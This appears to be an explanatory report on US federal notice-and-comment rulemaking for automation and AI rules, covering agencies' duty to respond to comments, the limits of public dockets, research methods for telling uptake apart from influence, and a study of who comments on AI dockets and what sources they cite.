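# Public comment records on automation and AI rules: who takes part and who influences the outcome

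## What is a rulemaking docket, and what does it record?

US federal agencies make most of their binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a draft, anyone may send written comments on it, and the agency then issues a final version with an explanation. Congress tends to set broad aims in statutes and leave the detail to agencies, so this process produces much of American law, from the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water to the timing of bridge openings. Agencies usually issue more than 3,000 final rules a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013). The agency keeps a public file for each proceeding, called the docket, which contains its notices, the comments and the supporting documents.

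Dockets on driverless vehicles, train crews, decision-making algorithms and general-purpose AI now hold thousands of comments from developers, unions, safety advocates and private individuals. They are the fullest public record of who asked the government for what. It is harder to say whether they also show which requests succeeded, because that depends a good deal on how the procedure works.

### From notice to court

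The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the steps for making a rule in section 553 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Some agencies start earlier than the Act requires, with an advance notice that asks questions before any rule text exists. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, did this in November 2020 when it was considering a safety framework for automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that do the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. The notice asked the public 25 questions, on topics ranging from NHTSA's legal authority to its research. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Automated Driving Regulation* (2021) that such a notice did not necessarily mean an overhaul of the rules was coming. An advance notice does not commit the agency to anything, but it reaches people while the content of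 a rule is still undecided.

The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give either the rule's terms or a description of the issues. The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). People may send "written data, views, or arguments". They don't have to give their names, and the agency doesn't have to check any names they give.

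Agency staff then process the comments in three phases, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Officials first log the comments, look for duplicates and post them. Subject experts then analyse their content, and finally the agency drafts its responses. A White House office reviews the more significant rules before they become final. Under the Act, the agency must include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose when it publishes the final rule. That statement has grown into the preamble, often far longer than the rule itself, in which the agency describes the comments and explains why it accepted or rejected them. With some exceptions, the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

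Anyone with legal standing can then sue. A court may strike down a rule if it finds the agency's action "arbitrary" or "capricious", or if the agency skipped a required step. Judges generally consider only the material the agency had in front of it, so lawyers write comments with a later lawsuit in mind.

Many rules do not go through this process. The Act exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, and it lets an agency skip the notice for "good cause", such as an emergency. GAO found that agencies published no proposed rule for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules from 2003 through 2010. Those rules have no pre-publication comments to study.

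### The duty to answer

Section 553 requires an agency to give "consideration" to comments but not to reply to them; courts created the duty to respond. Ronald Levin's *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025) traces that duty to the 1960s and 1970s, when agencies began to make much more policy by rule and courts wanted to see how they had dealt with the main objections. In *Portland Cement* (1973), a federal appeals court held that an agency's failure to respond mattered only if the comment met a threshold of materiality. In *Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), another held that an agency could not rationally make a rule while leaving vital questions "completely unanswered."

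For decades, then, an agency's answer to comments mattered as evidence that it had reasoned properly. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and said the Act itself requires an agency to "consider and respond to significant comments". The Court said this in passing, in a case about something else, and the remark is in tension with its 1978 ruling in *Vermont Yankee* that judges may not invent procedures with no root in a statute or regulation. Levin nonetheless regards the duty as secure. Appeals courts have since applied it without qualification, and four of the Court's conservative justices have relied on it in a dissent, despite their preference for reading statutes literally.

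Under the usual test, a comment is "significant" only if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Courts excuse agencies from answering comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried deep in a long advocacy document. A technical or legal comment therefore has leverage that a statement of opinion lacks. If someone writes that they do not trust robots, the agency has no factual or legal claim to rebut, and no court will fault it for not responding. If someone writes that the agency's cost estimate leaves out half the affected vehicles, and attaches the figures, the rule may rest on a mistake, and ignoring the comment gives opponents a ground for suing. The official advice on Regulations.gov, the government's main comment website, includes the sentence "A single, well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters."

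Failing to answer one objection properly can be enough to halt a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court froze a federal plan to curb air pollution that drifts across state lines because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not given a reasoned answer to the objection that the plan might no longer be cost-effective if it covered far fewer states than the agency had proposed. Four justices dissented, arguing that only one comment in a very large file had raised the point, and that it was ambiguous at best. Two appeals courts also disagreed over a land conservancy's comment on a tax regulation, with one finding the Treasury's answer too brief and the other finding that it owed no answer. Agency lawyers can't predict which court will review a rule, so they have good reason to answer any comment that looks technical.

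Anyone may submit a comment of this sort, but writing one takes engineers, economists and lawyers, and some commenters have many more of them than others. Levin notes the argument of the legal scholar Wendy Wagner and others that well-funded groups can flood an agency with material for strategic advantage. He also grants that the duty to respond slows rulemaking, but considers it more efficient than a fixed checklist of issues because commenters identify the points that matter. The duty only requires an agency to answer, so it may refuse every request in the docket if it gives decent reasons.

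Courts also limit how far an agency can change a proposal in response to comments. A final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people who read the proposal could reasonably have foreseen the result. Otherwise, those affected by a new provision would have had no chance to comment on it. An agency that wants to go further must publish a new proposal and start the comment period again. Readers can always foresee that an agency might drop something it proposed, as the Supreme Court noted in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), but a wholly new obligation is much harder to foresee. So when a firm wants a provision deleted, the agency can usually do so lawfully at once, while a union or safety group that wants an extra protection may have to wait another year or two for a new round of rulemaking, unless the agency raised the idea in its notice.

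*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split rules into single provisions and compared proposals with final rules in 6,954 dockets. About 57 percent of proposed provisions survived, most of them unchanged. Agencies dropped some 70,000 provisions and added about 72,000 new ones. These counts depend on how well software matches reworded passages, and they do not show why anything changed, but final rules clearly differ from proposals by more than minor corrections.

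### Proceedings in which no answer is owed

Unlike the binding rules described above, guidance explains how an agency reads the law or plans to use its powers, without creating new legal obligations. The Act exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from notice and comment. Agencies often invite comments on draft guidance anyway, but the Act does not require them to respond.

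A request for information constrains the agency even less. The agency asks questions without proposing a rule and can use the replies as it chooses. No final rule follows directly, so there is no preamble, and a commenter whose evidence the agency ignored has nothing to challenge in court. The comment may still persuade officials, but it lacks the threat of a lawsuit that gives a technical comment in a rulemaking its force. Advance notices work the same way until the agency proposes a rule, at which point a careful commenter will resubmit the important points.

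In most federal proceedings about AI as such, agencies seem to have had no duty to respond to comments, though the evidence is indirect. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", got 208 results, and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. The dockets include both proposed rules and requests for information, and the paper gives no count of each. But the government responses it lists as examples are guidance documents, white papers and reports, and the researchers write that so many of the proceedings have not led to regulation that they could not test whether comments had any effect. If anything, their sample makes agencies look more responsive than they are, since it includes only dockets that produced some government response.

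A rule on driverless trucks or the size of train crews need not mention artificial intelligence, so a search for that term can miss it. Binding rules on automation mostly fall under transport, employment, housing or health, and those are the dockets where the duty to answer comments applies.

### What Regulations.gov holds and omits

The E-Government Act of 2002 required agencies to accept comments electronically and put their dockets online as far as practical. Most do this through Regulations.gov, where a visitor can read an agency's notices, file a comment and look through other people's. Agencies also use the site for guidance and other notices that aren't part of a rulemaking.

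Regulations.gov does not cover the whole government. In March 2018 it listed 180 participating agencies and 128 non-participating ones, though most of the 128 issued less than one proposed rule a year. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission run their own systems. Comments sent to non-participating agencies do not appear on the site, which advises people to contact those agencies directly (Jenkins Law Library, 2021). Spangher and colleagues had to use 15 other systems to collect 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies for 2016 to 2026. The FCC received 30.6 million of them, so a count from Regulations.gov would have missed at least 72 percent. Most of that gap comes from a 2017 dispute over internet regulation, which drew about 25 million comments. Many came from mass comment campaigns, in which one group organises large numbers of identical or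 near-identical submissions.

The records of AI proceedings also have gaps. Tran and colleagues took some of their comments from the website of a federal research-coordination programme, and had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that were not public.

The number of comments shown on Regulations.gov may differ from the number an agency received. GAO found that six of the ten agencies it examined kept some duplicates outside the comment system, for instance in email archives. EPA's guidance was to post one copy from a mass campaign with a tally, while the agency that runs Medicare once posted more than 37,000 duplicates individually. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide from the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, explains that agencies may also withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information. This matters for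 automation rules because a developer's most persuasive data may be the data it least wants competitors to see. Private meetings with officials may also leave little or no record.

### Acknowledgement, uptake and influence

Suppose an agency proposes that firms running delivery robots must report any collision with a pedestrian within 24 hours. A robot makers' association asks for 72 hours and attaches data on how long its members take to retrieve sensor logs. A pedestrians' group asks the agency to publish every report. The agency sets the deadline at 72 hours in the final rule and explains in the preamble that it will not publish the reports because they may contain trade secrets.

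The pedestrians' group received an acknowledgement, meaning the agency mentioned or discussed its comment but changed nothing. The association got uptake, meaning a change in the final text matched what its comment asked for. Anyone can verify both from the docket.

Influence means causing a change that would not have happened without the comment or the commenter, and the docket may not show whether that happened. The association's data may have persuaded the agency to move to 72 hours. Or the agency's own engineers may have already found that their database could not handle reports any faster, and the agency would have made the change without any comments. The public file could look the same in both cases. It could also have no record of the influence if, before the agency published the proposal, the association's officers had talked it out of requiring a human minder for each robot.

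GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) surveyed 52 offices that write rules at the same ten agencies, and 49 said that comments had led to substantive changes in at least some final rules between 2013 and 2017. Of those, 24 said this was true of most or all of their rules. The offices were judging their own openness to comments, though, and the survey did not ask whose comments had led to the changes. An agency's acknowledgement of a comment is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because an agency that fears a lawsuit has good reason to discuss at length a comment it plans to reject.

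## How can anyone tell whether a comment changed a rule?

Nobody can rerun a rulemaking without a particular comment, so researchers compare what commenters asked for with what the agency did. Some read the documents and score each request by hand. Others count the comments that agencies cite in their preambles, or use language models to match millions of claims with individual provisions. These methods measure whether an agency acknowledged a comment or adopted what it asked for, but it is much harder to show that the comment influenced the rule.

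### Scoring requests by hand

The best-known study of this kind is Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They compared the preferences expressed in almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes between the proposed and final rules. Agencies appeared to move final rules towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what other commenters wanted. The pattern was stronger when business submitted a larger share of the comments. This finding contradicted Marissa Golden's 1998 study of rules at three agencies, including NHTSA, which had found little sign of undue business influence.

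Samples of a few dozen rules can easily produce conflicting results, and coarse scoring adds another source of error. If coders record only whether a commenter wanted more or less regulation, and the final rule is looser than the proposal, they count everyone who asked for less regulation as successful, including a firm whose specific request the agency refused.

*Policy Influence*, a study by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, starts instead with what organisations asked for. Coders noted each organisation's main demand and its top three specific demands, found the matching parts of the proposed and final rules, and scored the result from 2 (the agency did mostly what the organisation asked) to −2 (the rule moved the opposite way). They grouped organisations that lobbied together into coalitions, since allies who ask for the same thing win or lose together.

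The 2015 rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects shows how the scoring works. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sent a 69-page technical comment for itself and several allies, asking the government to keep the proposed protections for tributaries and strengthen three other parts of the rule. The final rule kept the tributary language and added some protection for waters such as prairie potholes, but left the exemptions for ditches and waste treatment systems unchanged, so the coalition scored 1. Another coder might disagree, but anyone can check the score against the documents.

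Across 228 coalitions, the strongest predictor of success was support for the proposed rule, which was associated with a score about 1.5 points higher on the five-point scale. Agencies often finalise a rule without changing it, so a group that endorses the draft counts as successful even if the agency ignores its comment. Larger coalitions also tended to do better. Business-led coalitions did no better than others, which differs from what the Yackees found. But Judge-Lord deliberately chose many rules that had attracted mass campaigns, so the sample leans towards high-profile, contested rules, and it is too small to rule out a modest business advantage. Business may do best on low-profile rules that nobody else comments on.

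Some groups do badly however researchers analyse the data. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* describes a hand-coded sample of 182 rulemakings in which tribal governments and community groups fighting local pollution were among the organisations least likely to get the policy changes they sought.

### Do mass campaigns help?

Steven Balla and colleagues (2020) studied 22 EPA rules and 1,049 mass comment campaigns about them. EPA was more likely to refer to the longer comments that organisations wrote themselves than to form letters. Several kinds of change, such as the date a rule took effect or the number of firms it covered, also matched the longer comments better than the form letters. Balla's team concluded that legal duties influence what an agency responds to more than political pressure does.

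Judge-Lord objects that this amounts to comparing the Sierra Club's lawyers with its digital team, when both work towards the same goal. The useful comparison is between technical comments with a campaign behind them and technical comments without one. Counting 1,049 separate campaigns on 22 rules also makes little sense, because on each rule most of them belonged to two or three coalitions.

Even on that fairer comparison, campaigns did not seem to help. Among coalitions led by private interests, those with a campaign scored about 0.4 points higher, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among public-interest coalitions, those with a campaign scored about one point lower than those without. Comparisons of the same organisation across several rules also showed no sign of a benefit. The coalition in the clean water case scored 1 with almost 944,000 comments supporting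 it, the same score that three environmental organisations received without a campaign on a 2009 rule about fine-particle pollution.

Form letters probably don't cause defeats. Advocacy groups run most of the campaigns, and they may campaign on rules where they expect to lose because they sometimes have other goals, such as recruiting members. Judge-Lord also suggests that campaigns work by drawing in members of Congress. According to the study's summary, coalitions with more legislators on their side did better, but in the main results the estimated effect of each extra legislator is close to zero.

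One case suggests that campaigns can influence a rule. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed the "Do Not Call" rule to curb telemarketing, thousands of people wrote in to support it. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" members of Congress whom the industry was relying on to kill or reverse the rule. If the officials are right, the comments kept the proposal alive, and a method that looks only for changed text would miss that effect.

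### Counting citations

In a rule's preamble, agencies often name the commenters whose points they discuss, usually in footnotes, so these citations are easy to count. Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and separated an agency's mention of a comment from any change to the binding text. According to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), Love found that roughly two thirds of the citations came with no responsive change, so a citation alone doesn't show that a comment changed a rule.

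The length of an agency's answer is also a poor guide to whether a comment changed a rule. *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro's study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies gave their most detailed answers to comments about a rule's legal basis, yet rarely changed the policy in response. That fits with agencies' duty to answer comments, since a long reply may only be a refusal written to hold up in court.

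Citations are more informative when researchers tie each one to a specific change. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, did this for 25 rules on corporate governance that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed and finalised between 2007 and 2023, with more than 6,600 comment letters. For each material change in a final rule, they found the letters that the SEC cited when explaining the change, then checked whether it went the way each letter wanted. Over 96 percent of letters from public companies favoured managers, by asking for less oversight or more discretion, compared with 8.4 percent of letters from individuals.

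A company's letter received 69 percent more citations than an academic's, and about 0.35 more net changes in its favour. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the length and sophistication of the letters. They think the SEC gives some commenters more weight because of who they are, including whether they can afford to sue.

This is better evidence than a raw count, but the SEC still chooses whom to cite. If fifty letters make the same point, it may name only the three best-known firms in the footnote. A company that writes a letter may also have met officials in private, and Du and colleagues accept that their measure could reflect the company's lobbying as a whole, not just its letter.

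### Matching claims to provisions with language models

Hand-coding takes teams of readers, so most such studies cover a few dozen rules. Spangher and colleagues tried to automate the work with DOCKET. The headline figure of 42.3 million comments is a little misleading here, because the matching covers only about 8.3 million comments from Regulations.gov that had usable text. They have not yet run it on comments from the FCC, the SEC and a few other agencies with their own systems.

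First, software groups near-identical comments so that a campaign of 50,000 form letters counts once. Language models then break proposed and final rules into provisions, each a single requirement, permission, prohibition, condition or exception. They also break comments into claims, and preambles into separate responses. This produced 13.6 million claims, about 676,000 provisions and about 94,000 responses.

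Comparing every claim with every provision would cost too much with any model, so the matching happens in stages. A fast search finds similar passages, a small classifier scores those pairs, and a larger language model judges every pair that scores above a low threshold. The same procedure links claims to proposed provisions, agency responses to comments, and claims to provisions in the final rule.

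Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. In the rest, the agency only acknowledged the comment or the model could not classify the response. The researchers also sampled 1,000 pairs, each made up of a commenter's claim and a matching provision in the final rule. Among the 800 pairs where the agency had modified a proposed provision, it used the commenter's wording in 10.8 percent and addressed the concern in its own words in another 11.8 percent. Among the 200 pairs where the provision was new, the figures were 26 percent and 32 percent.

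The sample includes only claims about provisions that the agency changed or added, so these rates are not the odds that a comment succeeds. If someone objected to a provision and the agency left it as it was, that failure is not in the sample. Agencies kept about six times as many proposed provisions unchanged as they modified. In 35 percent of the sampled pairs, the agency had rejected what the commenter wanted.

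An agency's stated agreement with a comment in a rule's preamble is a fairly good sign that it adopted the commenter's wording. Agencies did so 74 percent of the time when they expressed agreement, but less than 3 percent of the time when they disagreed or merely acknowledged the comment.

A human reviewer looked at 70 pairs without seeing the model's labels and confirmed 80 percent of those it had labelled as direct uptake. The reviewer also found borrowed wording in most of the pairs that the model had put in other categories, so the true rate could be higher. The researchers say in the main text that people checked 50 labels for each of eleven steps and found 95 percent accuracy. But the appendix describes a weaker test, in which one person checked about ten labels per step and could see the model's answer. When the team rechecked the provisions it had labelled as modified, about a quarter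 of the pairs were on different topics, which suggests that the 10.8 and 11.8 percent figures are quite noisy.

The small classifier performed poorly for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that matters most to driverless cars. The researchers tested it on pairs it had not seen, using F1, a score that penalises both missed matches and false ones and reaches 1 for perfect performance. It scored 0.69 overall and between 0.73 and 0.81 at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and three other agencies, but below 0.1 at NHTSA and five others. Each of those six low-scoring agencies had only 1 to 25 true matches to test against. Only 55 percent of NHTSA's comments had text that the software could analyse. DOCKET's uptake rates are therefore very weak evidence about rules for driverless cars.

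Even a correct match between a comment and a final rule can mislead. One of the eight strongest examples of uptake that Spangher and colleagues list comes from an FAA proposal to restrict a block of airspace. A commenter wrote that the area would be active fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary flight restriction would suit it better. The final rule limited use to no more than 36 days a year, but the commenter had wanted a different kind of restriction and was probably repeating a figure already in circulation, perhaps the agency's own.

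### Counting what survives

Before researchers can say that a comment changed a provision, they have to decide whether the provision changed at all, and their answers differ widely. DOCKET's survival rate was 57 percent. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 pairs of rules from the same decade and got 32 percent. Leahey's software breaks each sentence into who must do what and looks for the same structure in the final rule, so a provision counts as gone if the agency thoroughly rewrites the sentence but keeps its meaning. The rate varied by agency, from about 19 percent at the Interior Department to 57 percent at the Treasury.

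Fan and Yao studied only EPA rules and found that the agency had dropped fewer than 2 percent of proposed obligations. Their estimate of how many obligations were modified depended heavily on where their software looked for a match in the final rule. EPA often renumbers sections between the proposal and the final rule. The software classified 62 percent of obligations as modified when it searched only the same section, and 27 percent when that restriction was removed.

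The audit includes far fewer rules than DOCKET but was checked more thoroughly. It covers 36 EPA rulemakings and 70,075 comments from 2010 to 2022. The software found 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of the rulemakings, and commenters had addressed only 684 of them. EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the others.

Comparing obligations within the same rule does not clearly show that comments influenced revisions. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed obligations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. Comments may appear influential across rules because controversial rules attract more comments and also change more. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, and Fan and Yao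 suggest White House review, statutory deadlines, litigation and the agency's own reconsideration as more likely causes.

They also found that EPA revised obligations at similar rates whether commenters had opposed them (62.3 percent) or supported them (68.3 percent). They take this as evidence that the agency does not simply add up preferences. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a "revised" obligation might be stricter or looser than before. The two rates could be this similar even if EPA had loosened the obligations that commenters opposed and tightened the ones they supported.

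Fan and Yao then tested their software, which had used similarity of wording to separate editorial changes from substantive ones, against their own reading. They independently read 150 pairs without seeing the software's labels and asked whether a regulated firm would have to behave differently. They agreed with each other on 96 percent of the pairs. On editorial versus substantive changes, the software's labels matched theirs only slightly more often than chance would produce, because an edit such as changing a deadline from 30 days to 90 barely alters a sentence but matters a lot to the firm that has to meet it.

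Despite its title, the audit provides less evidence about who gets heeded. The bulk data from Regulations.gov leave the organisation field blank, so Fan and Yao had to guess from comment titles whether an organisation or an individual had written each one. When they used a stricter version of this method, organisations supplied most of the comments on only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations, too few for a comparison. More than half of all EPA comments consist solely of an attached file, and the researchers recovered the text of only 1,634 of these for their sample. Organisations often send their comments as PDFs, so the best-resourced commenters are probably underrepresented.

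### Full uptake with no influence

The main problem is that a final rule can match a comment that had no influence on it, and better software would not solve this. Suppose an agency is writing a rule on training for the people who supervise driverless test vehicles. Its staff privately think 40 hours is right, but they propose 60. The industry asks for 40 and attaches a cost study. The final rule requires 40, and its preamble cites the study. A hand coder would give the industry the top score, and a language model would find the number 40 in the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Uptake is total, but the industry had no influence, because the agency would have settled on 40 hours even if nobody had commented.

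The docket shows the final number but not the number the agency would have reached without the industry's comment, and measuring the industry's influence requires comparing the two.

| Hours the agency would have required without the industry's comment | Proposed | Final | Change on the record | Industry's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 hours fewer | None |
| 50 | 60 | 40 | 20 hours fewer | 10 hours fewer |
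| 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 hours fewer | 20 hours fewer |

The record can also hide a comment's influence. Suppose an agency cut its proposed training requirement to 40 hours after a union asked for 80, but would have cut it to 30 without the union's letter. The rule moved away from what the union wanted, so the union appears to have lost, even though its letter saved 10 hours of training.

Agencies have good reasons to propose more requirements than they want. The logical outgrowth test makes it easier to cut a requirement than to add one, and a visible concession makes the agency look responsive and may persuade someone not to sue. Leahey found that proposed obligations are over six times as likely to disappear as to reappear in modified form. That would fit this strategy, although the ratio is partly due to how the software treats rewritten sentences. Leahey suggests that groups may be spending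 money on comments about provisions that were never likely to become law.

An agency can also propose a weaker rule than it wants. If its staff want 60 hours but expect the industry to fight that, they may propose 40, and the industry will have weakened the rule before the comment period opens. Judge-Lord notes that every study of the comment period misses this influence, because officials can anticipate pressure while drafting.

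In a formal model by the political scientist Brian Libgober, which Judge-Lord describes, an agency chooses a final policy based on its own view and how much each potential commenter likes the policy, weighted by how much the agency cares about that commenter. The weights are fixed, so a comment can tell the agency what someone wants but cannot make the agency care about them more. In this model, a firm might win in docket after docket because the agency already gave it a high weight, regardless of the quality of its comments. Judge-Lord points out that the model cannot explain why some rules attract comments and still don't change, since people who knew the weights would not comment if they were certain to lose. Judge-Lord's version lets comments and political pressure change the weights, so persuasion is possible.

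### The case for real influence

Few researchers now think that comments are purely symbolic. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) lists studies that found evidence of influence at the Federal Reserve, the EPA and the Departments of Transportation and Labor. But the list includes the Yackees' work, which infers influence from the match between requests and changes, and the 40-hour example undermines that inference. Libgober and Rashin also note that organisations can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a professional comment. That spending suggests comments sometimes work, although a comment can also be worth paying for if it helps prepare a lawsuit.

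Their own study helps show how comments might work. They coded 300 comments from organised interests on 30 rules at six financial agencies for information and threats. About 80 percent contained only information, such as data or descriptions of a policy's effects. Threats to go to court or to Congress were rare, and richer organisations were no more likely to make them. So most commenters behave as if regulators can learn something. But an organisation can prepare for a lawsuit without mentioning one, and coders would classify a well-documented objection about costs as information even if the organisation's lawyers wrote it with a court in mind.

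Du and colleagues make the most direct argument against the idea that agencies plan their concessions in advance. They looked at share prices in the three days around the release of each final SEC rule. Where the SEC had cited a firm's pro-management letter when making a pro-management change, the firm's shares fell by 0.7 percent relative to the market. Where it had not, the shares rose by 0.7 percent. They reason that if the SEC had always planned to soften its rules and investors had known it, prices would already have reflected the change and would have moved little when the final rule came out.

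The argument counts against a retreat that investors expected, but not against one that only the SEC's staff knew about. In the training example, if investors had believed the 60-hour proposal, share prices would have moved when the agency announced 40 hours, even though the industry's comment had made no difference. The price data do show that investors learned something new from the final rules.

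For a single rule, the most convincing evidence is usually a comment containing a detail that the agency was unlikely to have already, such as a firm's unpublished test results, followed by a change that depends on that detail and a preamble that credits it. If a commenter suggests a round number and the agency adopts it, that is much weaker evidence, because the agency could have picked the number itself. Evidence from outside the comment file also helps, such as an earlier draft or an internal memo that records what officials planned before the comments arrived.

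## Who comments on AI rules, and what evidence do they bring?

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington studied what commenters on AI submitted, whereas the studies above mostly examined what agencies did with comments. In November 2026 they reported on 40 federal dockets that received 13,698 comments, identifying who wrote the longer comments and which sources those commenters cited. They wanted to test the common worry that companies can steer AI regulators because they know more about the technology, and they found little sign that comments alone let companies do this. Their counts are a good guide to who cites published work, but a weak test of that worry.

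### From 13,698 comments to 2,664

The team first removed every comment shorter than two pages, because earlier research had found little substance in short submissions. This eliminated 10,452 comments, about three quarters of the total. Individuals wrote 8,327 of them. The other 2,125 had no author information, and most were about a paragraph long.

The team then dropped images, spreadsheets, extra attachments and near-identical letters from mass comment campaigns. In one pair of campaign letters, an animator and a small-business owner complained in almost the same words that AI companies had trained their systems on people's work without consent or payment. Individuals had written at least 61 percent of the original comments, but businesses were the largest group among the 2,664 that remained.

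The researchers sorted commenters into six types: individuals, businesses, trade associations and other coalitions, civil society organisations, universities, and government bodies. Software assigned each organisation a code from the government's industry classification. It got 84 of 100 test cases right, and the team kept only the codes the software rated as confident. Unions have no category of their own, so the study can't show what evidence they brought.

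A language model then extracted the citations, with a separate prompt for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers checked it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found between 81 and 90 percent of the marked items, depending on the type, and about 80 percent of what it extracted was correct. Simple rules classified most of the sources, and a second model searched the web to identify the rest. People checked 623 of the second model's answers and found three errors. Of the 26,540 citations in the final count, 54 percent were to websites, 20 percent to research articles, 19 percent to government documents and 6 percent to laws and court cases.

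### How many sources each group cites

The main analysis compares comments of equal length and adjusts for some organisations and dockets having more citations than others. It gives each group's citations as a multiple of the business figure, which is about four citations for a comment of typical length. The counts in the last column are each group's multiple times the business figure.

| Commenter | Multiple of the business figure | 95 percent confidence interval for the multiple | Citations in a comment of typical length |
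|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | – | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |

The gaps between businesses and every other group are fairly clear, but the last four groups are too close to rank. The counts describe a typical commenter. Long comments and a few heavy citers raise the average across the whole set to about ten citations per comment.

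Businesses relied mostly on websites. For every 100 websites, they cited about 32 government documents, 17 research articles and 6 legal sources. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did in comments of the same length. Government bodies cited 3.4 times as many government documents as businesses and 5.6 times as many research articles. Their larger lead on research doesn't quite fit Tran and colleagues' claim that each institution cites the kind of knowledge it produces, with government bodies citing government documents. In the paper's detailed results, only civil society organisations and trade associations clearly cited more legal sources than businesses, although the abstract says universities and government bodies cited significantly more.

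Trade associations cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as businesses and 2.3 times as many government documents, but about the same number of research articles. The researchers suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms writing informally about their own experience and associations making the case in the legal terms agencies use. A company that belongs to an association effectively comments twice, the second time with many more sources. The trade association category also includes coalitions that may have nothing to do with industry, so its figures in the table are only a rough guide to what industry's representatives do.

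### Citing one's own work

Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 56 percent cited something from their own organisation at least once, and no group differed reliably from the others. The team had expected industry to cite its own evidence more than other commenters did, as an earlier study had found in food companies' submissions on public health.

Thirty-eight commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, about 55 each. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of capture through comments comes from this small set of organisations rather than from industry as a whole. That seems too strong. An organisation may cite itself often because it has done much of the research on a subject, and the study did not examine what the citations were for.

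The discussion section also says that businesses most often refer to their own research, but the results contradict this. Universities' own work made up 40 percent of their citations to research articles, compared with 16 percent for businesses. Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, made up 64 percent of business self-citations and 38 percent of university self-citations. That comparison includes only 117 business self-citations, and the researchers present it as a lead for further work.

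Preprints were common in every group's comments and made up 42 percent of all citations to research articles. Their share did not differ reliably between groups once the analysis adjusted for comment length and repeated comments from the same organisation. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and some of the others were probably too recent to have done so. A regulator who accepts only peer-reviewed work would therefore have to ignore a large share of the research in these dockets, including research cited by commenters other than companies.

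### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret these differences using two roles described by the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, while an honest broker uses it to widen the range of options officials can consider. The researchers call businesses issue advocates because businesses cite little and rely on their own status and experience. They call civil society organisations honest brokers because these groups cite many sources of every kind.

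The data can't support those labels. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed, and they treat citations as a sign of a comment's capacity to widen or narrow the debate. A comment can cite a wide variety of sources and still offer the agency only one option. For example, a civil liberties group that wants a ban on facial recognition in housing might cite ten news stories, six journal articles and four statutes, all in favour of a ban, while a company might cite nothing and set out three workable ways to write the rule. Citations are a poor sign even of a comment's capacity to affect the debate, since advocates of every kind have good reason to cite heavily.

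### Information capture

The worry behind the study comes from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Regulatory capture in the older sense usually relied on winning officials over, for instance with the prospect of a job in the industry. In information capture, a group gains control of a rule through the amount of information it supplies and the resources needed to deal with it. This can happen even when officials try hard to resist it, or when nobody intends it.

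An agency has to accept comments of any length and pay staff to read them, whereas an appeal court limits the length of a brief and sometimes sets its margins and font size. The agency must also answer the significant points, so a firm that may want to sue later has good reason to raise every objection it can think of.

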